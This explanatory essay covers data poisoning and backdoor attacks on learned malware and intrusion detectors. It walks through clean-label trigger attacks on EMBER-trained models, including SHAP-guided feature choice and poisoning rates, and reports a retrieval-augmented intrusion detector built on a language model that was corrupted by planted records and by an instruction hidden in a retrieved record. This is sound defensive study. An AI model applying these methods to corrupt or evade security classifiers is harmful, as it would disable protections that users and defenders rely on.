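# Why learned security classifiers are vulnerable through their own training pipeline

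## How a security classifier is built and whom its builder has to trust

A security classifier is a program that sorts files, messages, network traffic or alerts into malicious and benign, using rules that a learning algorithm has derived from examples. Malware detectors, spam filters and intrusion detectors commonly contain one. For older antivirus products, an analyst extracted an identifying pattern, called a signature, from a piece of malware (malicious software), and the product searched other files for it. Malware authors learned to evade signatures by changing a file's form while keeping its function. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues recount in *FDM* (2026) that this is a large part of why the field turned to machine learning.

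A learned classifier can catch files that no analyst has seen, but its behaviour depends on its whole training pipeline: the collected samples, their labels, the software that turns files into numbers, the training run, the tests, and the later rounds of retraining. Much of this pipeline comes from people the builder does not know, including some who write malware.

Security companies mostly keep their pipelines private. EMBER, a dataset drawn from 1.1 million Windows program files, is a widely used public counterpart. Anderson and Roth, both at the security company Endgame, published it in *EMBER* (2018) together with their code and a working detector. They wanted malware researchers to have a common benchmark like those that image recognition researchers had long had.

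### Samples and labels

EMBER's training set holds 300,000 malicious files, 300,000 benign files and 300,000 unlabelled files. The unlabelled files are included for research on methods that can use such data. The remaining 200,000 files, half of them malicious, form the test set. All the labelled files were available on VirusTotal, a scanning website. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, anyone can upload a file, and more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists examine it. The site then shares the results with the uploader and the participating companies, which use them to improve their systems. Paying customers may also get the file.

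Commercial builders use a service like this as a threat feed, a stream of files and reports, largely from the public, that security companies buy or share. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical vendor as acquiring large volumes of labelled files from such platforms and adding a small vetted set of its own. The security company CrowdStrike (2022) described a store of billions of files from customers' machines and public malware collections, growing by about 86 million new hashes a day (a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Nobody at the company can know why each file exists, or whether someone submitted it to shape the collection.

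One obstacle to building a classifier without outsiders is the number of samples it needs. Commercial malware models train on "tens to hundreds of millions of samples", according to Harang and Rudd's *SOREL-20M* (2020), which describes a dataset released by the security firms Sophos and ReversingLabs. SecurityWeek reported that FireEye, another vendor, assembled more than 300 million for one product. The supply also keeps changing. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports an average of 500,000 malicious files detected per day in 2025, 7% more than the year before. At ten minutes a file, checking one day's files by hand would take more than 10,000 analysts a full working day.

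Harmless software, or goodware, is harder to collect than malware. Companies write programs for their own use, popular programs circulate in many versions, and the same source code yields different files under different compilers. Copyright often forbids sharing benign programs, whereas researchers share malware freely. A benign collection that is too narrow may lead to many false alarms. Anderson and Roth tested an earlier free detector from Adobe that had learned from about 16,000 benign files, largely Windows components, and it flagged 53% of the harmless programs in EMBER's test files as malicious. Critics had already suggested that the tool mostly separated Windows components from everything else. Anderson and Roth thought their result supported this, though they could not rule out that the tool's training data were simply out of date. Whatever the cause, a builder who uses only software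 it can personally vouch for risks a detector that fails on other software.

Each training file also needs a label, the answer that the classifier should reproduce: 1 for malicious, 0 for benign. Labeling a file by hand can take even a trained analyst a long time, so builders use the verdicts of existing antivirus engines. EMBER counts a file as malicious if more than 40 engines on VirusTotal flagged it and as benign if none did. Files in between are excluded, which is why its makers call the dataset relatively "easy".

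In *EMBER2024*, the successor with 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labeled a file malicious only if at least five engines with no known business ties to one another flagged it, because engines that share technology or data do not produce independent results. They labeled a file benign only if no engine flagged it in a new scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They also collected 6,315 files that every engine had passed at first and that at least five unrelated engines later flagged. A builder who had fixed the labels on the first day would have trained the detector to treat these files as harmless.

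Arp, Quiring and colleagues point out in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) that VirusTotal's verdicts are not always consistent, and recommend checking labels by hand where possible, at least on a random sample. For most files, the builder has to accept the judgement of dozens of companies whose methods it cannot inspect. Some of these companies' engines are also learned classifiers, with their own feeds and labels.

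### Features and training

EMBER's detector works on a feature vector, a fixed-length list of 2,351 numbers that summarises the file. The numbers include the file's size, the frequency of each possible byte value, the properties of the file's sections and the number of web addresses in its text. A program can call any of a vast number of functions in other software, so a fixed formula assigns each function name to one of 1,024 slots. Two files with the same 2,351 numbers get the same verdict, even if their contents differ.

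Anderson and Roth used LIEF, a library that other people maintain, to read these values out of Windows programs. Joyce and colleagues later switched to another library, pefile, because the old versions of LIEF that EMBER depended on had become difficult to install. Builders rarely audit such libraries line by line, yet a fault in one, accidental or deliberate, could change the values for every file it reads.

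Training then fits a function to the pairs of vectors and labels. In the notation of *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), *x* is a file's feature vector, *y* is its label (0 or 1), and the detector *f* returns a malware score *f(x)* between 0 and 1. Anderson and Roth built their detector with LightGBM, an openly available library, which they used to build a hundred decision trees one after another. A tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each path through it ends in a number that the program adds to the file's score. The algorithm picks each new tree's questions to reduce the errors that the earlier trees still make on the labelled examples, so a different set of examples would have produced different questions.

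The EMBER model took three hours to train on a 2015 laptop. Larger datasets need larger machines, and Harang and Rudd rented a server from Amazon to train their LightGBM model on 12.7 million files. Training software also makes random choices, such as which examples and features each tree uses. Harang and Rudd trained each of their two kinds of model five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix those choices, and reported the average and spread across runs. Severi and colleagues observe that security companies are generally wary of handing over training, so they do it in-house or rent the hardware and keep control of the software. Even then, a builder relies on the cloud provider and on whoever wrote the learning library.

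### Testing and the threshold

Before release, the builder tests the detector on held-out files, which were not used in training. EMBER's test files first appeared in the last two months of 2017, after all the training files, because a deployed detector has to judge software newer than its training data. Arp and colleagues warn that studies that mix past and future samples overestimate their detectors' performance.

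To turn scores into verdicts, the builder picks a threshold above which a file counts as malicious. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (harmless files that the detector flags) but increases false negatives (malicious files that it misses). At a threshold of 0.871, the EMBER detector flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless test files and catches about 93% of malicious ones. If the builder tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches 98.2%.

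Because most files on a real computer are harmless, the looser setting produces many false alarms. If there are 100 benign files for every malicious one, roughly half of all alarms are false at the looser setting, compared with about a tenth at the stricter one. According to CrowdStrike, a false alarm can set off a clean-up that takes down services and pulls analysts away from real attacks. Builders therefore have good reason to prefer a strict threshold and accept some missed malware.

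Harang and Rudd argue that EMBER's test set is too small to measure false positive rates of one in a thousand or lower with much confidence, because the estimate then rests on so few errors. The test files also came from the same public source as the training files, and the same engines labelled them, so the test measures only agreement with those engines on the sort of file that people submit. A builder who distrusts the feed therefore can't use a test set drawn from it as an independent check.

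### Deployment and retraining

The finished detector runs on customers' machines and soon starts to go out of date. Joyce and colleagues found that theirs still performed well over the twelve weeks after its training data ended, but did clearly worse on 75 malware families absent from that data. Builders therefore retrain their detectors. In the notation above, a detector *f*<sup>(t)</sup> trained on the dataset *D*<sup>(t)</sup> receives a new batch of unlabelled files. The builder obtains labels for some of these files, adds the labelled files to *D*<sup>(t)</sup> to form *D*<sup>(t+1)</sup>, and trains the next detector on the result.

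In the current products that Vhito and colleagues describe, the program on the customer's machine checks a file against known signatures, then has a local model score it, and uploads it to the vendor if the score is high enough. The vendor's tools and analysts examine the upload, and the vendor sends an updated model to every protected machine. CrowdStrike likewise uses both its correct and its mistaken detections in the next round of training. The outsiders whom the builder has to trust now include anyone who can get a file onto a customer's computer. In the design Vhito and colleagues describe, a file that the current model scores as harmless never reaches the vendor by this route, so the malicious files that the model misjudges most badly are the least likely to be used to correct the next model.

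### The argument in premises

The worry about security classifiers can be put as a short argument.

1. The training data with their labels, the code, and the random choices made during training together determine which verdict the finished classifier gives on every possible input.
2. Outsiders supply part of the data and part of the code, and attackers are among these outsiders.
3. The usual acceptance test measures average error on a held-out sample. It gives little information about inputs that are rare in that sample or absent from it.
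4. Therefore an outsider can gain influence over particular verdicts without the test showing it.

Data, code and chance determine the classifier, so it gives a verdict on every possible file, including kinds of file that nobody thought about. The role of outsiders follows from the pipeline just described. The argument depends mostly on the claim about testing, for which we can make a rough calculation using EMBER2024.

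Joyce and colleagues report their detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the ordinary test set the AUC was 0.9969, so the detector ranked about 3 pairs in 1,000 the wrong way round. On the 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus engine had at first missed, it was 0.9542, or about 46 wrong pairs in 1,000, some fifteen times as many. Yet if all these files were added to the ordinary test set, they would make up 2% of its malware and lower the AUC only to about 0.996. An average can therefore hide a serious weakness on a small group of files. This example shows only that, because nobody planted the weakness, as far as anyone knows. A planted weakness could affect far fewer files. If 20 of EMBER's 100,000 malicious test files carried a pattern that always made the detector classify them as benign, the measured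 detection rate would fall by at most 0.02 percentage points. If none carried it, the rate would not change at all.

Vendors also test their models on more than benchmarks. Before releasing a new model, CrowdStrike runs it over stored feature vectors of files found on a significant number of devices, a far larger sample than any benchmark. This check serves mainly to find false positives, and because it covers common files, it can't include malware that its author has not yet released.

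This conclusion is only about what can happen. Experiments would have to determine how much of the data an attacker must supply, how precisely the attacker could predict the result, and whether better checks would find the tampering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in models, takes the possibility seriously for AI systems in general. It judges it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside data and models it uses, and its opening example is an intrusion detector with corrupted training data.

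Much of this holds for any model that learns from other people's data, but in security some of those people gain when the model fails. People who write digits for a handwriting recogniser may write sloppily, but they gain nothing if it misreads a seven. A malware detector learns from malicious and harmless files, and attackers write the malicious ones. The builder cannot exclude attackers' files from the training set, because the detector needs malicious examples to learn from. Attackers can also write harmless programs and submit those.

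Attackers also profit from specific errors. Someone who distributes malware needs false negatives on that malware. They can change the file until a finished detector passes it (evasion) or corrupt the data from which the next detector learns (poisoning). They gain nothing from changing the detector's performance on other people's files, and a visible drop would alert the vendor. An attacker who poisons the training data would therefore prefer to leave the detector's average performance, which the acceptance test measures, unchanged.

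## How corrupting the training differs from evading a finished classifier

Evasion changes an input so that a finished classifier gets it wrong, whereas poisoning changes the training data so that the resulting classifier makes mistakes, either on a few inputs the attacker has chosen or on a great many. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the trained model give the attacker's chosen verdict whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. Inputs without the trigger get their usual verdicts.

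### A detector with one number

Suppose a detector gives each file a single suspicion score, and training only sets the threshold. The training set contains 100 benign files, whose scores average 2, and a collection of malware, whose scores average 8. The builder puts the threshold at the midpoint, 5. The attacker has a malicious file that scores 6, so the detector flags it.

To evade this detector, the attacker has to alter the file until it scores below 5. To poison it, the attacker leaves the file alone and gets 50 files that score 9 into the training set with the label "benign". The benign average rises from 2 to (100 × 2 + 50 × 9) / 150, or 4.33. The threshold, midway between the benign average and the malicious average of 8, rises from 5 to 6.17, so the malicious file now passes.

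Forty-one such files would have been enough, or a single file scoring 205 if scores had no upper limit. The damage therefore depends on what the attacker may submit as well as how much. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) separates bounded attacks, which can shift training examples only by a limited amount, from unbounded ones, which can insert any data point.

The arithmetic is the same whether the 50 files are mislabelled malware or harmless programs that happen to look suspicious. A builder who rechecked every label would catch only the mislabelled malware.

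This poisoning is crude because the new threshold also lets through other attackers' malware that scores between 5 and 6.17. A test set with enough such malware would show the damage. The attacker can't target the poisoning more narrowly when the detector uses only one number per file. A detector that uses thousands of features can learn a rule that applies only to files with a rare pattern, which makes a backdoor possible.

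### The two optimisation problems

Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, treat a detector as a function *f* that returns 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. If θ stands for everything that training settled, such as the questions in a decision tree or the threshold in the example, the evader's problem is:

minimise the size of δ, subject to *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ) = 0 and δ ∈ Δ(*x*)

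Here *x* is the feature vector of a file that the detector flags, δ is the change to it, and Δ(*x*) is the set of changes that leave the program working as before. The evader cannot change θ, and usually looks for a small δ because large changes may arouse suspicion or break the program.

The poisoner changes θ indirectly, through the data:

choose *P* ∈ *S* to minimise *A*(θ̂), where θ̂ is the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*) + λρ(θ), summed over all (*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*) in *D* ∪ *P*

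*D* is the honest training set of files *x<sub>i</sub>* with labels *y<sub>i</sub>*, and *P* is the attacker's contribution. *S* contains every contribution the attacker could make, given limits on the number of files, their contents and their labels. The expression after "minimises" is the defender's training run, in the form that *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives for many learning methods. The loss ℓ is a penalty for each wrong answer, ρ(θ) measures how complicated the classifier is, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts.

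*A*(θ̂) is the attacker's own penalty, for example the share of the attacker's malware that the new classifier still flags. For a backdoor, the attacker computes *A* on malware that carries the trigger, and can increase the penalty for every other verdict that changes.

This is a two-level problem, because the attacker can judge a candidate *P* only by working out how it would change the classifier that the defender's training produces. The second level makes exact answers much harder to find. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. If the attacker may change the features freely, a one-line formula gives the smallest change that evades it. For poisoning, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that computing how much tampering it takes to change a single verdict of such a classifier is NP-complete, so no known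 method is fast in every case.

This difficulty does not help defenders much. An attacker needs only a contribution that works, even if it is larger than necessary, as when 50 files were used and 41 would have been enough. Defenders would like to know the exact margin of safety, but they usually have to settle for upper and lower bounds on it.

### A taxonomy of attacks

The usual vocabulary for attacks on learning systems goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which used an intrusion detector as its running example. An attack is causative if it influences the training, and exploratory if it only exploits the trained classifier. An integrity attack gets hostile inputs through, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The 2006 definition of an availability attack covered both false positives and false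 negatives, whereas the 2010 version emphasises false positives, which block legitimate inputs. An attack is targeted if the attacker cares about a particular input, and indiscriminate if any of a broad class will do, though this distinction is a matter of degree.

The 2010 paper illustrates the taxonomy with a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | A spammer sends harmless messages that contain the words of a coming campaign, so that the retrained filter lets the campaign through. | An attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks normal mail. |
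| **Exploratory** | A spammer disguises or replaces telltale words until the message passes. | A spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, and bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. |

Each of the four can be targeted or indiscriminate, although the flood of replies can only target an inbox, not a particular message. The causative integrity attack can be very simple. A filter that looks only at which words occur can't distinguish the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" from the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A spammer could send the harmless version until the filter learned to accept it, and then send the sales pitch. The malware author who wants one program to pass the next detector is also planning a targeted causative integrity attack.

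In 2010 Barreno and colleagues knew of few exploratory availability attacks on the learning component. Kozák and Jureček have since made some by taking tools that alter malware until a detector passes it and reversing the stopping rule, which produced harmless programs that the detector flags. These programs fooled the detector as well as the altered malware did, and they did more damage when used to poison a training set.

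The 2010 paper also describes attack and defence as a game. The defender chooses a learning method, and in the exploratory game the attacker then chooses how to generate the inputs that the finished classifier will face. In the causative game the attacker makes that choice and also chooses how to influence the training data. Many learning methods assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, and a causative attacker can break that assumption by manipulating the training data, the later inputs, or both.

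Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li about an attacker who controls a share β of the training examples and can write anything into them. If the builder wants an error rate of at most ε, the attacker can in general prevent this once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 1%, just under 1% of the data is enough. The theorem concerns guarantees that a learning method can make for every possible problem, so a particular detector may withstand more. It also concerns overall error, so an attacker who wants only a few files to pass may need less.

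### Timing, access, reach, visibility and repair

An attacker evading a finished classifier can try a change, check the verdict and try again, whereas one poisoning the training data has to act before the classifier is trained and then wait for the next training round. Barreno and colleagues consider the main difficulty for a spammer who prepares the filter with harmless messages to be making sure that it retrains on them before the spam campaign starts.

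Evaders and poisoners also need different access. An evader needs the detector itself, or one that behaves like it. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reviews several tools that alter malware automatically. One evaded the EMBER detector 54% of the time but commercial antivirus engines only about 2% of the time. The makers of another tool, however, reported success rates above 90% against two commercial engines. A poisoner can do without the detector but needs a route into the training data, which a public threat feed may provide.

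The two attacks differ less clearly in how many later files they affect. An evader usually has to alter each file, whereas a backdoor works on any file that carries the trigger. *RAMP* (2026), a study of backdoors in malware detectors, counts this lasting effect as an advantage over evasion. But it also describes MalPatch, an evasion method that finds one patch to add to many different malicious files, so an attacker can reuse the patch much like a trigger. The patch is likely to stop working once the vendor trains on correctly labelled files that contain it. A backdoor is likely to return if the vendor retrains on the same poisoned data.

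Evasion doesn't change the classifier or its test results, so the only evidence is in the altered file. Poisoning changes the classifier, but whether a test shows the change depends on the attacker's goal. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple kinds of model on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. When they gave 20% of the images random wrong labels, the accuracy of the worst-affected model fell by 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one point.

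They then planted a backdoor instead, by stamping a small white square on between 5% and 20% of the images and relabelling them all as one digit. The models classified at least 98% of stamped test images as that digit, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.2 points. Results on pictures of clothing were similar, though accuracy fell by up to 3.3 points.

Košťál and Jureček found the same contrast in malware. They produced altered versions of about 44,000 malicious files and trained EMBER-type detectors with and without some of them in the training data. The detector trained without altered files missed 26.1% of those held back for testing. When altered files labeled "benign" made up 0.5% of the training data, the detector missed 92.8%. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.996 on ordinary test files in both cases.

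The training data covered only 17 malware families, and the unpoisoned detector did badly on a second, more varied collection, so the exact figures may not hold for other data. A detector trained on that second collection missed 72.9% of altered files before any poisoning, and poisoning it with mislabelled files raised that rate.

A vendor who discovers an evading file can label it malicious, distribute a signature for it and include it in the next training round. If the vendor instead discovers poisoning, it must first find the responsible files among what may be billions, then retrain without them or with corrected labels.

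### Cases near the line

A backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, once to plant the rule and once to put the trigger into a later input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) handles this by treating training and use as one function, which takes a training set and an input and returns a verdict. The verdict is (*R*, ρ)-robust if it stays the same whenever an attacker changes the training set by at most *R* and the input by at most ρ. (This ρ is a distance, unrelated to the complexity penalty above.)

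When *R* = 0, this describes resistance to evasion. When ρ = 0, it describes resistance to poisoning that leaves the later input unchanged, as in the threshold example. Backdoors require both *R* and ρ to be above zero. A classifier could pass each separate test and still fail the joint one, because the altered data and the altered input may have an effect only in combination.

In principle, we could still classify backdoors by asking whether the altered input would have fooled a classifier trained on honest data. The attack is evasion if it would, and otherwise the training must have been corrupted. But an investigator with only the finished model may be unable to apply this test. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports "natural backdoors", patterns that act like triggers in image classifiers that nobody had poisoned. Some worked on more than 70%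 of images even in models trained to resist small alterations. An attacker who uses such a pattern is evading the classifier, although the behaviour looks just like that of a planted backdoor.

A detector that looks up part of its knowledge while in use is harder to fit into the definitions. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion detector built around a language model. To classify a network connection, the model reads the five most similar records from a store of 2,000 labelled examples. The researchers then simulated an attacker who adds records of attack traffic labelled "benign" to the store.

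At a poisoning rate of 30%, the detector's F1 score, averaged over ten classes of traffic, fell from 0.270 to 0.167. One or two planted records had no effect, because the model processed them alongside genuine ones. The detector was weak even before the attack; an ordinary tree-based classifier scored 0.678 on the same connections.

The store serves the same purpose as training data, so this attack belongs with poisoning, although nobody retrained the language model and a definition limited to changing the training data would exclude it. A nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the oldest learning methods, also just keeps labelled examples and consults the most similar ones, and adding false examples to it is poisoning. The attack on the store also takes place before the input arrives and changes verdicts on traffic that the attacker has not altered. It differs only in being easier to repair,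 because once the operator deletes the false records, they cannot affect the next verdict.

The operator still has to find these records. Apurba and colleagues tested a defence that moves suspicious records down the ranking. They describe a "recovery" of 57% of the clean score at the highest poisoning rate, but the defended detector scored 0.154 there, slightly below the undefended one. The defence brought no gain at any poisoning rate of 5% or more. They also tried hiding an instruction to the language model inside a retrieved record. This changed the verdict in at most 2.4% of cases when the model read five records, but in 35% to 55% when it read only one.

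### Does training against evasion also protect against poisoning?

The most common defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the builder trains the classifier on altered inputs with their correct labels. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write it as:

min<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*x′<sub>i</sub>* ∈ *B*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)</sub> ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x′<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*)

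For each training example *x<sub>i</sub>*, the inner step searches a permitted range *B*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) for the altered version *x′<sub>i</sub>* on which the classifier does worst. The outer step adjusts θ to improve the classifier's performance on those versions. This training should teach the classifier to ignore a trigger if the trigger is only a small alteration, but it relies on the given examples and labels, which a poisoner corrupts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that adversarial training may harden a classifier without revealing a backdoor in its training set.

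Adversarial training may even make classifiers easier to backdoor, as Weng, Lee and Wu reported for image classifiers in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020). They added a small trigger to 5% of the training images, all from the class the attacker wanted the model to predict, and left the labels correct. On handwritten digits, adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 17.2% to 67.2%. The rate rose from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on the much larger ImageNet collection.

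Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a model rely less on faint patterns, which small alterations can erase, and more on bold, consistent ones, which triggers are designed to be. NeurIPS's published review of the paper (2020) recommended a narrower claim than a general trade-off, namely that robust models use different features and therefore more readily learn triggers that agree with the image's label.

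Other experiments support the narrower reading. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) found that adversarial training cut backdoor success from 100% to between 0% and 5%. With 5% of the data corrupted, the adversarially trained model got 7% of its training examples wrong, compared with 1% for the ordinary model. This suggests it failed to learn the planted examples, whose labels contradicted the images. The images Weng and colleagues planted had correct labels, so a model could fit them without this conflict, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

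Gao and colleagues showed that the kind of alteration matters as well. On CIFAR-10, training against small changes in pixel values at first made a patch-shaped trigger more effective. It removed the backdoor only when the permitted changes were so large that ordinary accuracy fell to about 70%. Training against small shifts in the position of pixels cut the same trigger's success from 100% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 84%. It worked poorly against a trigger blended faintly over the whole image, but training against changes in pixel values cut that trigger's success from 98% to 5%. Combining the two kinds of training cut average success across seven attacks from 97% to 2.4% and lowered accuracy by about 13 points.

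Adversarial training can stop backdoors whose triggers resemble the alterations used in the training, but the builder doesn't know the trigger in advance, and an attacker can choose one that survives the training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor in image models that was as effective after adversarial training as before, even though the training made the models much harder to evade.

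The loss of accuracy may also be unavoidable. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies a method similar to adversarial training that penalises a model for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. It proves, in a simplified mathematical model of wide neural networks, that the penalty weakens backdoor poisoning but always reduces the network's ability to fit its data. For an anti-malware vendor, losing even one or two points of accuracy could mean an unacceptable number of false alarms.

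All these results come from images, where an alteration is a change in pixels and the experimenter knows the correct label. For malware, the closest evidence is again from Košťál and Jureček, who varied the share of altered files that carried the wrong label. In their first collection, adding altered files to the training data made the detector better at catching such files when all the labels were correct, and usually still helped when 10% were wrong. When 20% or more were wrong, it made the detector worse. A vendor who hardens a detector this way with altered files from a public feed usually gets the labels from a group of antivirus engines, which the alterations may also have fooled.

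## When attackers supply correctly labelled samples

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker poisons a detector with correctly labelled samples, so there is no need to fool the antivirus engines that label a public threat feed. In the threshold example, 50 harmless programs that looked suspicious did the same damage as mislabelled malware. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker adds one pattern to many harmless programs and submits them. The engines correctly label the programs benign, the vendor trains on them, and the new detector may learn that the pattern is a sign of harmless software. The attacker then adds the pattern to malware to get it past the detector.

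The term "clean-label" comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), a study of image classifiers in which a trusted authority, not the attacker, labelled the planted images. The attack used no trigger and made a network misclassify one specific, unaltered image. In distinguishing dogs from fish, it always worked when the network was adapted from an existing one. When every layer was retrained, it worked up to 60% of the time with 50 planted images. Severi and colleagues trace the idea back to a 2006 attack by Newsome, Karp and Song on a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. The attackers led the program to rely on irrelevant features, which they then left out of the real worm.

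For malware, Severi and colleagues think an attacker has little choice but to work with correct labels, because several independent engines assign them.

### Why harmless files can plant a rule

Suppose a detector gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features it finds in a file. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>) turns the sum *s* into a malware score between 0 and 1. A malicious file with *s* = 3 scores 0.95. If no training file contains a certain pattern, its weight *w* stays at 0, and adding the pattern to the malicious file changes nothing. If poisoning lowers *w* to −4, adding the pattern drops the file's sum to −1 and its score to 0.27, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 lets the file through.

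Training adjusts *w* in small steps. With the penalty that such detectors commonly use, each step is proportional to:

−Σ (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*), summed over the training files that contain the pattern

The label *y<sub>i</sub>* is 0 for a benign file, so each planted file lowers the weight by *p<sub>i</sub>*, its current score. A malicious file with the same pattern raises the weight by 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*. The attacker therefore benefits from planting many files and from choosing a pattern that little malware already has. Planted files with higher scores also have more effect, since a file that scores 0.85 lowers the weight 85 times as much as one that scores 0.01.

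Severi and colleagues explain that planted files form a dense cluster, and that training moves the decision boundary (the line between files the detector passes and files it flags) to fit them. The boundary moves most easily where other files are sparse or the detector's confidence is low.

The same sum shows why correct labels make the attack harder. An ordinary harmless program already gets a low score because of its other features, so training on it changes the pattern's weight only slightly. Malware mislabelled as harmless starts with a score close to 1, so the error is nearly as large as possible and the weight changes much more. Boosted decision trees behave similarly, because each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

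### What attribution scores contribute

To get a large effect from few files, an attacker has to know which features the detector relies on. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a file's raw score among its features:

*s* = φ<sub>0</sub> + φ<sub>1</sub> + … + φ<sub>*M*</sub>

Here φ<sub>0</sub> is a starting value, and each other φ is one feature's contribution. A positive contribution pushes the verdict towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign". Adding up the contributions over many files shows which features matter most and where the detector only weakly favours either verdict. An attacker can use this calculation on any kind of model, including decision trees and neural networks. The detector does not use these scores, and the backdoor does not depend on them once the attacker has chosen the pattern.

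The researchers compared two kinds of pattern. They built "independent" patterns one feature at a time, which soon produces a combination that no real file has. Little in the rest of the training data then contradicts the planted files, but they are easy to spot. The "combined" pattern uses a combination that already occurs in real goodware, so the planted files blend in.

### The first experiments on malware detectors

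Severi and colleagues attacked two detectors trained on EMBER's 600,000 labelled files: the LightGBM model and a four-layer neural network. They added 6,000 harmless files to the training data, a poisoning rate of 1%, each with a trigger that set 8 of the 2,351 features. Of the malware that the unpoisoned LightGBM model had caught, the poisoned model caught only 2.8% once the trigger was added. With 1,500 planted files, it caught 31%. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so the usual acceptance test would not have revealed the attack.

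The neural network resisted the attack better than LightGBM. With a combined pattern of 16 features and 1% poisoning, it still caught 11% of triggered malware, while LightGBM caught less than 0.1%. Larger triggers helped the attacker more than extra files did. With one independent pattern of 16 features, detection rose from 21% to 54% as the number of planted files went from 3,000 to 12,000, which the density explanation does not predict.

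These attackers could set any feature to any value found in benign files, which is possible in a table of numbers but not in a working program. All but 35 of the features come from the formula that assigns names to slots, and it is very hard to work backwards from a desired slot value to a change in the file. Of those 35, the researchers found 17 that they could change without disturbing others. They also varied what the attacker knew about the detector and its data. The results at a poisoning rate of 1% were:

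| What the attacker could change and knew | Detector | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any 8 features; full knowledge | LightGBM | 2.8% |
| Any 16 features; no access to the model | LightGBM | about 18% |
| 17 fixed features; full knowledge | LightGBM | 56% to 83%, depending on the pattern |
| 17 fixed features; could only query the model | LightGBM | 45% |
| 17 fixed features; no access to the model | LightGBM | 55% |
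| 17 fixed features; no access to the model | Neural network | 57% |
| 17 fixed features; no access to the model, a fifth of the data, combined pattern | LightGBM | about 89% |

An attacker who can only query the model should not do better than one who knows everything, so differences of about ten points between rows probably mean little. The drop from free choice of features to 17 features is much larger. The 83% figure is for the combined pattern, which was also the hardest to filter out, so a realistic attacker had to give up some attack strength to avoid detection. Poisoning more files could recover some of that strength. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the 17-feature attack on LightGBM came close to the unrestricted attack at 1%.

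The researchers also tried to add the LightGBM pattern to real programs, 100 harmless and 100 malicious, and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. Their tool could add the pattern to 75 of the harmless programs, all of which still counted as benign. Before any change, 93 of the malicious programs behaved maliciously, but only 47 still did so with the pattern added. Most of the files the tool could not alter were too large for the pattern. An attacker who writes new programs to suit the pattern could avoid much of this loss.

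Attacks on detectors for other file types gave similar results at somewhat higher poisoning rates. A detector for malicious PDFs caught only 21% of triggered files at a poisoning rate of 1.5%. One for Android apps caught only 43% at a rate of 2%, even though the attacker had computed the pattern on a different model.

### What later tests confirmed and weakened

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, repeated the experiment on EMBER's 2018 edition and on the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024. They trained LightGBM detectors on a fifth of each training set, allowed the attacker 17 features on the older data and 19 on the newer, and poisoned 1% of the files. When they planted the trigger in randomly chosen harmless programs, one of the 2020 patterns had an attack success rate of 70% on the older data but only 15% on the newer.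 The two datasets differ in age, size and features, so the comparison does not show which difference protected the newer detector.

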